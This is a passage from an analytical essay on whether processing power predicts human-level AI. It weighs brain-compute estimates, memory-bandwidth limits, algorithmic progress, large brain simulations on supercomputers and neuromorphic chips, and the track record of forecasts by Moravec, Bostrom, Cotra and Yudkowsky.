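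This progress will run out, however, because four bits can't be halved many more times. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Tim Dettmers (2026) describes leaving this line of research in 2024, partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. He had been one of the field's best-known researchers and had developed widely used methods for storing a model's weights in fewer bits. Anyone who extends a chart of peak FLOP/s into the future should check how much of the past rise came from using fewer bits.

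Zeros cause a similar problem. If a program updates the reference brain every millisecond, only one synapse in a thousand has received a spike since the last update. A dense program multiplies by every synapse, so it does 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and needs 200 reference chips for its arithmetic. A sparse program does only 10^15 FLOP/s, which one chip can handle, but it still needs at least 30 chips for their memory bandwidth. If enough copies share the dense program's memory traffic to keep its chips busy, the sparse program does 1/200 as many operations but still needs about 1/7 as many chips. The H100's ability to skip zeros doesn't help, because it works only when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and a brain's inactive synapses don't.

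### Brains, GPUs and the cost of moving data

A GPU keeps its weights in memory and moves them to the arithmetic units each time it uses them, whereas a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place. *Neuromorphic* chips copy the brain by putting memory beside the arithmetic units, and many also communicate by spikes.

Cannell, whose exchange with Byrnes about memory came up earlier, has worked out what the difference costs in energy. He puts the cost of sending a bit along a wire at about 10^-13 joules per millimetre. If a brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses of five bits each, and a GPU's memory is three centimetres from its arithmetic units, then reading every synapse once takes

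10^15 bits × 30 mm × 10^-13 joules = 3,000 joules.

Doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain moves only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, and it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. Most of the 300 kilowatts goes to reading synapses that no spike has reached. By the same formula, a program that read only the active synapses of the reference brain would use about 2.4 kilowatts, still over a hundred times the brain's 20 watts.

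Cannell also compares two machines that each run on ten watts and can read 10^14 bytes a second. One has 10^14 bytes of memory and reads all of it once a second. The other has 10^8 bytes, about the size of a GPU's fastest memory, and reads it a million times a second. The machines have the same throughput, but Cannell thinks the large, slow one is much the better learner, because a system that learns has to keep some record of what it has encountered. He estimates that a person takes in around 10^15 bits in a lifetime, about what the synapses could store, though both figures are rough.

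He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit on energy for a machine of its size, and that efficient human-level hardware must resemble it. If so, hardware would also have little room to improve past the human level. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* applies the efficiency argument to the idea that AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

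Several readers disputed the physics. One pointed out that an ordinary network cable carries ten billion bits a second over 100 metres, using two to five watts at each end. Counting traffic in both directions, the cable uses 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per millimetre than Cannell's figure. His figure does fit measurements of the much thinner wires on chips, but it is evidently not a fundamental physical limit.

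Others thought energy was the wrong thing to measure. A bird flies further per calorie than an airliner, but people cross the Atlantic by airliner because it is faster and fuel is cheap. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network at about a kilowatt each. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each copy's electricity costs less than $900 a year. Cannell agreed in the discussion that a thousandfold disadvantage in energy wouldn't prevent such systems, though a billionfold one would. The inefficiency of GPUs is therefore a reason to expect large electricity bills, but it is little evidence about whether they have enough processing power.

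A third criticism is that Cannell shows, at most, that the brain runs its own program efficiently, and some other program might need far less work. One reader gave the example of computing a sine. A programmer who must deliver the answer within two clock ticks has to store an enormous table of answers. With ten ticks the table can be smaller, and with 200 a short formula can replace it. Neurons are so slow that evolution could only use methods with few sequential steps, even if they took vast numbers of synapses. A fast chip could use methods with more sequential steps but less total work.

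Cannell replies that trained networks often resemble parts of the brain, such as the first stages of vision, and that this suggests the brain's methods are near the best available. But those networks also run on highly parallel hardware and have a limited number of layers, so they may resemble brains because people built them under similar restrictions. The resemblance isn't strong evidence about programs that nobody has tried.

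### Programs that need fewer operations

A program that sorts n items by comparing each one with every other takes about n² steps, while a good one takes about n log n. For a million items, the good program does 50,000 times less work, and for a billion items, over 30 million times less. In this case, the saving from a better program grows with the size of the job.

AI researchers make a similar estimate for training neural networks, which they call *algorithmic progress*. They measure how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's result. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months. The estimate came from a statistical model fitted to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023.

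Estimates from late 2025 are higher and much further apart. Epoch AI estimated about sixfold progress a year from models' scores on many tests, with a range from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave 16- to 60-fold.

| Yearly fall in training computation | Fall over three years, training | Fall over three years, running |
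|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI, 2024) | 23-fold | 5-fold |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI, 2025) | 216-fold | 15-fold |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 4,100-fold | 64-fold |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 216,000-fold | 465-fold |

Estimates for the brain cover running but not training, so they are comparable with the last column. That column assumes the usual 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, training a model with N weights takes about 120N² FLOP and generating a token takes about 2N, so the compute needed to run a model falls only with the square root of the compute needed to train it. In practice, developers often train a small model for longer to reduce the compute needed to run it, and models that reason at length generate many more tokens per answer, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

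The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly the computation needed for a level of ability falls after some company has reached it. A company that is catching up can train its model on the leader's outputs and copy what worked. The first company to reach a level has no such help, and that is the case that matters for forecasting human-level AI. Companies have also mostly stopped publishing how much computation they use for training, so researchers often have to guess. Any estimate based on test scores also rises if developers have prepared their models for the tests.

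Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from. Epoch AI's earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold improvement in total. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

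The group closed most of the gap by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a type of recurrent network that it replaced, grew as the models got larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error falls as C^-a, where C is the number of operations used in training, and that the newer design's exponent a is 1.2 times the older one's. The older design then needs C^1.2 operations to match what the newer one achieves with C. That is a thousand times as many at C = 10^15, and ten thousand times as many at 10^20. After including gains that grow with scale, Gundlach and his colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold improvement, most of which came from the move to transformers.

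This weakens the case for correcting FLOP/s by a factor. If the factor grows with scale, an estimate from today's models may not hold for larger ones. And if most of a decade's progress came from one invention, the average yearly gain is a poor guide to the next three years, when there may be no such invention or a better one.

The chip factor and the program factor also depend on each other. An LSTM has to read a text in order even during training, so the transformer makes better use of a parallel chip as well as needing fewer operations. Multiplying a factor measured on one chip by a factor measured for another program can therefore give the wrong answer, as it would for DeepSeek's models on a TPU.

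Total computation is still a useful measure in a weaker sense. For a given program and kind of chip, more computation is better, and the correction between similar chips is small. Over longer periods, the correction for programs is large and uncertain. Epoch AI's range alone allows for a 50-fold difference after one year, and a sevenfold difference for running a program.

### Dettmers and Fu on physical limits

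In December 2025 Dettmers published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (He later said that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text, mostly from his dictation.) He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do everything people can, including physical work. His argument starts with the difficulty of moving data. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but fetching numbers from a distance improves much less, so memory takes up more and more of each chip. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaFLOP/s, but that this speed would be useless because no memory could supply data fast enough.

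From there he argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked in about 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He says steady progress in AI has always taken exponentially growing resources, and that better chips used to offset the cost of that growth. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and he predicted that scaling would last one or two more years.

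Dettmers's claim about 2018 can be roughly checked. The V100, on sale since 2017, cost about $10,000 and already had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's chief executive put the price of a B200-generation chip at $30,000 to $40,000. At $40,000, the newer chip provides about five times as many 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar as the V100, so Dettmers is wrong about arithmetic. But bandwidth per dollar has only about doubled, so he is nearly right about bandwidth, which he considers more important. A forecaster who looked only at FLOP/s would have missed this slower improvement.

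Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU code at the cloud company Together AI, answered a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 use only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training could bring the next tenfold performance gain. He also argues that current models tell us little about current hardware, because their makers trained them on older chips and the largest new clusters had hardly come into use.

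A tenfold gain from higher utilization and lower precision is plausible in theory. Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, for 50 days at 57.8% of its TPU v4 chips' peak speed, nearly three times the 20% that Fu reports. The B200 does about four times as many operations per second at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about twelvefold, which algorithmic progress would match in less than a year and a half at Epoch AI's central rate.

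But programmers can't recover all of the capacity that low utilisation leaves unused. DeepSeek-V3 skips most of its weights for each token, whereas PaLM used them all. This makes the chips harder to keep busy, but it saves much more arithmetic than they could have done in the extra idle time. When models answer users, the arithmetic units are often idle because they are waiting for memory, which is Dettmers's complaint. Fu's single-digit figures therefore support Dettmers's premise at least as much as they count against his conclusion.

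Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* According to its published description, Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused capacity, while both were keen on AI agents and expected more varied hardware and model designs. They seem to disagree mostly about how much further the remaining gains can go.

Physical limits can't rule out human-level thinking, since a brain does it on 20 watts. They could only rule it out for a certain kind of machine, and Dettmers would need to estimate how much computation or data movement the thinking takes to show that they do. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, mentions people who dismiss AGI because they believe running it would take an extraordinary amount of hardware. Dettmers argues that chips will stop improving, not that AGI would need that much hardware, and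 much of the rest of his case is about the cost of collecting data for robots and whether the robots' work would pay. If the reference brain is anywhere near right, a cluster of 100,000 H100s already has the memory for 80 separate brains, and that would remain true even if chips never improved.

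## What have brain simulations on supercomputers run short of?

Neuroscientists have simulated networks of billions of neurons on some of the world's largest supercomputers. They mostly wanted to study the brain or prepare their software for doing so, but their runs also show which resource a machine runs short of first when it simulates a brain. Memory has usually limited the size of the network. The simulation's speed has depended more on how quickly the machine could find and deliver spikes than on how quickly it could do arithmetic.

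### One time step

Most of the largest simulations use *point neurons*, which ignore the shape of the cell and give each neuron a single voltage. NEST, an open-source program behind several of the record runs, typically advances such a network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The work has four parts:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them have fired.
2. It sends the identity of each neuron that fired to other processors.
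3. A processor that receives a spike looks up which of its own neurons have synapses from the sender.
4. It adds the weight of each of these synapses to the target's input, timed to take effect after the connection's delay. If the synapse can learn, the processor also updates the weight.

Only the first part is steady arithmetic on numbers stored together in memory. The second uses the interconnect. The third and fourth access scattered memory locations and do a few operations at each one.

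Connection delays help a little. If the fastest connection in the network takes 1.5 milliseconds, no neuron can affect another sooner than that, so the processors can do 15 updates between spike exchanges. This reduces the number of exchanges for each second of brain time from 10,000 to 667.

### A hundredth of a brain on the K computer

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used NEST software on Japan's K computer to run the largest general neuronal network simulation up to that time, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network, according to Scientific Computing World. The run used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

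Memory limited the size of the network. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes a slightly larger version, with 11.1 trillion synapses, that used all of the roughly 1.3 petabytes of memory available. That is nearly 120 bytes per synapse, compared with the one byte assumed for the reference brain. At 120 bytes per synapse, the reference brain would need about 150,000 H100s for its memory instead of 1,250.

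Much of this memory was used to find synapses rather than to describe them. The machine had about 660,000 cores and each neuron had only 6,000 outgoing synapses, so a given neuron had no targets on most cores and just one on nearly all the rest. Yet the simulation program, NEST, kept lists designed for many targets of many types. Kunkel and her colleagues rewrote these lists for the case of a single target, and the largest network that fitted on about 200,000 cores grew from 100 million neurons to 510 million. An earlier simulation by another group had managed 1.62 billion neurons with only 16 bytes per synapse, but it relied on a fixed modular network structure, whereas NEST has to accept any wiring a neuroscientist asks for.

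The K computer had far more arithmetic than this network needed. The neurons in Kunkel's version fired 4.5 times a second on average. If those in the 40-minute run did the same, their synapses received about 4.7 × 10^13 spikes in one second of brain time. At ten FLOP per spike, that is about 5 × 10^14 FLOP. Updating 1.73 billion neurons 10,000 times, at perhaps 20 FLOP each, adds 3.5 × 10^14. The machine's peak was 11.3 petaFLOP/s, so in 40 minutes it could have done 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP:

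8 × 10^14 / (2.7 × 10^19) ≈ 0.003%.

Many of the synapses could learn, which takes extra arithmetic. But even at 100 FLOP per spike, the simulation used only about 0.02% of the machine's peak capacity over the run, and at peak speed the machine would have finished in under half a second. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have been that the simulation would run faster than real time.

The cores probably spent much of the missing time checking spikes they didn't need. That version of NEST sent every spike in the network to every processor, and each core then checked whether it held any of the sending neuron's targets. For each second of simulated brain activity, each core checked about 7.8 billion spikes, fewer than 1% of which had targets on that core. The lookup table was too large for the fast caches. If each check took 100 nanoseconds, a typical delay for reading main memory, the checks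 alone would have taken 13 minutes.

### The same machines with better software

Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, changed NEST so that each processor sends a spike only to the processors that need it. The sender then has to store the locations of all its neurons' targets, at eight bytes per target. The new version still used less memory overall, because a processor no longer needed a table covering every neuron in the network. It fitted 16.8 trillion synapses on K with memory left over.

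The new version also cut the time needed to simulate one second of activity in a network of half a billion neurons from about 30 minutes to about five on JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer with a peak of 5.9 petaFLOP/s. The speedup came entirely from software, partly because of the directed messages and partly because the new version could use more threads on each processor. The tiny utilisation on K was therefore partly due to the program and isn't necessarily a permanent property of brain simulation.

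The team also tested how much extra processors could speed up the simulation of a much smaller network, with 1.15 million neurons and 13 billion synapses. The old version stopped getting faster at 2,048 processors and then slowed down. The new one kept improving up to 8,192 processors, where simulating one second of activity took 16 seconds. Jordan and colleagues attribute the limit mainly to communication. At that point each processor had only about 140 neurons to update but still had to take part in every exchange of spikes.

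The substitution argument clearly fails here. Those 8,192 processors have a combined peak of 1.7 petaFLOP/s, more than the reference brain's budget, and the network had about a hundred-thousandth of the brain's neurons. The simulation still ran 16 times too slowly, and adding more of the same processors no longer helped.

### The scale of the human brain

In 2013 OIST, the Okinawa research institute that took part in the K run, reported hopes that Japan would have computers a hundred times as powerful as K by 2019, and that these could simulate the whole brain at the level of single neurons and synapses. The first machines of that power arrived a few years late, and some simulations are now about the size of the whole brain.

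*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how strongly to connect the blocks, and drew the individual connections at random. The calculation took about 48 minutes, plus some time waiting for communication. The paper doesn't say how much brain time this covered, so readers can't calculate how much slower than a real brain the simulation ran.

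The run used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (each a small computer with two processors), whose combined peak is about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, and it sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of the peak. Feng and colleagues give three reasons for the difficulty of such simulations:

- **Small messages.** The average message held 357 bytes, while network links typically need several thousand bytes per message to approach full speed.
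- **Memory access.** Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, so the processors spend much of that stage waiting for data. Several threads may also try to change the same neuron's input at once, and preventing this costs time.
- **Memory capacity.** The full network needs at least 4,608 nodes just to fit.

Those 4,608 nodes have enough memory for only one reference brain, but their combined peak of about 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s is enough processing power for more than 500.

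The team's remedy for small messages relies on the slowness of signals in the brain. The average connection in the model has a delay of about 76 time steps, so most spikes don't have to arrive straight away. The program sends the urgent ones first, bundles others travelling in the same direction, and moves them while the processors are calculating. Compared with standard methods, this made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. But when the team spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little calculation left to cover the time spent on communication, and efficiency fell to 71%. To save memory, the team can regenerate fixed connections instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

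LineShine's score on the sparse-matrix test HPCG would have been a good guide to this result, unlike its peak FLOP/s. The whole machine reached 22.00 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, close to the simulation's 24.44. The match is partly luck, since the simulation used only four-fifths of the machine, but both programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory.

The plans for JUPITER, a German supercomputer, also depend on memory. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a GPU version of NEST could fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in its memory, about the size of the human cortex. This is a projection, although Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated it. The largest network the team actually ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian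 machine Leonardo. For larger sizes, the researchers had four GPUs build their own share of a huge network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This shows whether the network would fit and how long it would take to set up, but not how fast it would run, because the four GPUs never simulated any activity.

They also ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 V100 GPUs. Each area needed its own GPU because of the memory limit, and the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time.

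### Fewer synapses, or more detail

The resource that a simulation runs short of depends on the brain tissue being simulated. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* reports a model of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The model had 68 billion neurons, about 40 times as many as the 2013 run on the same machine, and ran 578 times slower than real time. Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives thousands. The cerebellum is also arranged in regular sheets, so the program could divide it into tiles and assign one to each processor. The number of neurons a machine can hold is therefore not very informative without the number of synapses per neuron.

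Arithmetic matters more in more detailed simulations. A *multi-compartment* model divides each neuron into many short sections and calculates the voltage in each. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2020 Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 such neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that the detailed part didn't end at an artificial edge. In 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. Feng and colleagues' summary of that run gives an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s on 145,728 nodes.

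The mouse simulation used about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s for each of its 9 million neurons, compared with 10^4 in the reference brain. Simulating a human brain at the same level of detail would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and more than that in real time if the mouse simulation ran slower than a real mouse brain. Although the run was heavy on arithmetic, it used less than 2% of the 442 petaFLOP/s that Fugaku reaches on HPL, and came much closer to the machine's HPCG score of 16 petaFLOP/s.

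### Small circuits and neuromorphic chips

Simulations of small neural networks can run faster than the tissue they copy. A long-standing common benchmark is a model of the cortex under about a square millimetre of surface, with roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2022 Anno Kurth and colleagues ran it faster than real time on ordinary server processors. The whole model fits easily in one server, so few or no spikes have to cross a slow connection between machines.

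*Constructive community race* (2025) compares systems by how long they take to simulate one second of this circuit's activity. In one study it covers, the circuit ran faster on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU, than on a V100, which has nearly 50% more memory bandwidth and cost many times more. This is probably because each time step of such a small network involves too little work to use either chip fully, so the delay in starting and finishing each step matters more than either chip's capacity.

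Neuromorphic chips avoid much of the time and energy spent fetching data, but they still run short of memory for synapses. Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, and Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. About 90 such machines could hold the reference brain's neurons, but holding its 10^14 synapses would take nearly 800.

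A neuromorphic chip may run out of memory for a real brain's connections well before it reaches its rated number of neurons or synapses. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes fitting the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 chips. By Intel's figures for Hala Point, 12 chips have room for 12 million neurons and 1.3 billion synapses, so the fly's brain used about 1% of the neuron capacity and 4% of the synapse capacity. It needed that many chips because each core has limited memory for incoming and outgoing connections, and some of a fly's neurons have a great many. Like a GPU's peak FLOP/s, a neuromorphic chip's neuron count can therefore mislead a buyer.

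| Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (2013) | K, 82,944 processors | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | Memory capacity, sorting through spikes |
| Random network (2018) | JUQUEEN, whole machine | 0.5 billion | 5.8 trillion | 300 | Memory capacity, spike delivery |
| Small random network (2018) | JUQUEEN, 8,192 processors | 1.15 million | 13 billion | 16 | Communication |
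| Macaque visual areas (2025) | 32 V100 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 | GPU memory |
| Human cortex (projection, 2025) | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | not run | GPU memory |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons (2025) | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | – | – |
| Whole human brain (2026) | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | Small messages, memory access and capacity |
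| Cortical circuit (2022) | Ordinary server processors | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | less than 1 | Probably delay per step |
| Fruit-fly brain (2025) | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 | 50 million | – | Connection memory in each core |

(A dash marks a figure that the works named above don't give.)

### Copying a brain and matching one

These runs measure the computing resources needed to simulate neurons, which an AI system doesn't have to do. The transformer PaLM used 57.8% of its chips' peak speed in training, compared with 1.1% for the brain simulation on LineShine. So the simulations are weak evidence against a forecaster who expects human-level AI to come from programs like today's.

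The simulations are stronger evidence against a common way of using the brain estimates. Carlsmith's main method counts the arithmetic in a model of neurons and synapses, and people then compare the result with a chip's peak speed. That comparison takes the amount of work from one kind of program and the speed from another. A program that did the counted work, spike by spike, would run far below the chip's peak. A program that ran near the peak would be doing different work, and nobody has counted how much of that work a human-level mind needs.

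The simulations also can't show that any amount of hardware is *enough* for intelligence. Feng and colleagues used a part of LineShine whose peak FLOP/s equals that of more than 2,000 reference brains. The results they show are the firing of 5,638 neurons in a touch-sensing area, which is steady in a normal brain and more irregular in one with epilepsy. The network can't learn, because its synapses are fixed. The team left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across the whole brain. The network's failure to think also doesn't suggest that it needed a bigger machine, because its builders didn't know the real connections or their strengths, and more FLOP/s wouldn't have supplied them.

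Many of the synapses in the K and JUQUEEN networks could change with experience, but the networks were wired at random and had nothing to learn. Kunkel and colleagues say they aimed to provide the technology, not to gain insight into the brain. The cerebellum model did somewhat better, reproducing activity seen in animals during a simple eye-movement task.

Slow simulations also make learning hard to study. At the speed of the 2013 run, giving a network 25 years of experience would take 60,000 years, and at the macaque model's speed it would still take 375. AI developers avoid this delay by training on many examples at once, but a faithful copy of one brain has to go through its experiences in order.

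## How well has processing power alone predicted progress in AI?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil predicted when computers would reach the brain's processing power. Most of their dates have passed, so we can now check whether the hardware arrived on time and whether human-level AI came with it.

### McCarthy and Moravec

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was trying to make the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, judge depth from pairs of camera images, and the machine was hopelessly slow. He reasoned that if it couldn't do this small part of a nervous system's job in real time,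 it couldn't do the whole job.

Moravec and his colleagues used machines that ran at about one million operations per second. ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph, so such a machine would take nearly three hours to label one and 300,000 years to train the network. A cleverer program might need far less computation, so this doesn't refute McCarthy. But nobody has found one in fifty years, and researchers with a PDP-10 could never have discovered today's methods by trying them out.

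Moravec also had an explanation for AI's slow decades, which Bostrom quotes. Computers gave more operations per dollar every year, but AI budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, but the machines still ran at roughly 1 MIPS. When their computing power rose to 100 MIPS in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and computers began to recognise speech. The timing fits Moravec's view well, though researchers were also improving their methods in those years.

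Hans Moravec repeatedly pushed back his forecasts. In 1974 he thought 10^12 operations per second would be enough, and that an Apollo-scale project could build such a machine in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the requirement to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again to 10^14, which he expected from a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. His estimate had grown a hundredfold, but much of the delay came from his giving up hope that anyone would pay for a giant AI computer.

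### The dates and what happened

The table treats a FLOP as one operation, which is generous to the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Operations per second | Expected | Reached | AI at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13, supercomputer | about 2010 | early 2000s | Champion-level chess; driverless vehicles failed within eight miles in a desert race |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14, supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course |
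| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17, supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2016 (peak), 2018 (Linpack) | Champion-level Go; programs wrote short passages of text |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10^14, $1,000 computer | about 2030 | nearly, in 2022 | The first widely used chatbots |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16, $1,000 computer | 2023 | not yet | – |

The entry for 2022 is the RTX 4090, which does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and cost $1,599, not including the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's forecast was far too high, at more than 200 times that speed. The supercomputer forecasts were good or too cautious. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) dates the first 10^13 machine to 2008, but Moravec's own account includes several from the early 2000s. One, at Virginia Tech, consisted of 1,100 Macintoshes and cost about $6 million.

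Human-level AI did not arrive when hardware passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power. In October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L was running at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, and Bostrom added a postscript to his paper saying that the estimate had been exceeded. He also noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he again reported none, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

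Driverless vehicles improved greatly between DARPA's two desert races without a new generation of computers. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered about seven miles, and nineteen months later five vehicles finished a course of similar difficulty. Faster computers may have helped a little, but most of the gain must have come from better software and engineering.

Bostrom was right about the speed of computers but wrong about the software they would run. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. Neural networks did begin to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin that year, but neuroscience had little to do with it. The winning network learned by backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the network's weights. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation scaled poorly beyond a few thousand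 neurons, and he thought rules closer to the brain's might do better.

Moravec's forecast of about 2030 for cheap machines has held up best, although that date hasn't arrived yet. Price may be a better guide than the speed of the top supercomputer because it determines how much computation researchers can afford in total, including failed experiments. Bostrom allowed for this by adding up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers.

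### From running a system to training one

By 2020, it was obvious that the older forecasts had left out the computation needed to train a system. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, points to a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10^17 FLOP/s, which could run ten human-level systems if each needs 10^16 FLOP/s. We don't have those systems because training one takes far more computation. The smallest of the main training estimates below, 10^30 FLOP, would occupy that supercomputer for 300,000 years.

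Ajeya Cotra built her forecast around this number. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her framework treats computation as the key bottleneck, so the year when developers can afford enough of it stands in for the year when the AI arrives. Alexander describes her steps roughly as follows:

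1. Take Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Multiply by ten, on the judgement that engineers' designs are less efficient than evolved ones.
2. Assume that each adjustable weight accounts for about ten FLOP per second. A system running at 10^16 FLOP/s then has 10^15 weights, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3.
3. Use trends from existing networks to estimate the training computation. This depends on the *horizon*, or how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well.
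4. Make three more estimates by other routes, and give each one a weight.
5. Reduce the requirement every year as methods improve, and compare it with what the richest developer could buy.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
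| One human childhood and youth | 10^24 | 5% |
| All animal brains in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| A network with as many weights as the genome has information | 10^33 | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The childhood figure is 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. The evolution figure multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at once and 10^5 FLOP/s for each, as if every animal were a tiny worm.

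In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better methods to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. From these forecasts, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

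### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought forecasts of human-level AI based on biological numbers were worthless, whichever number they started from. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know next to nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

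He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They presumably use operations in completely different ways too, and he thinks comparing brains and chips by their operations seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

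The analogy with watts works well against Moravec's threshold. It works less well against training computation, because researchers have measured how a network's errors fall as they use more operations to train it, and no such curve relates intelligence to watts. But a curve measured on existing networks doesn't show where on it a human would be, which is what the comparison with the brain was meant to establish. Yudkowsky's objection to the threshold therefore holds even if the curve is reliable.

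He also argued that the estimates were likely to be too high, because knowledge accumulates and the computation needed to build a mind by the best known method can only fall. He thought Cotra's allowance for better methods was far too smooth. By his reckoning, it implied that someone with the techniques of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation, which he found absurd.

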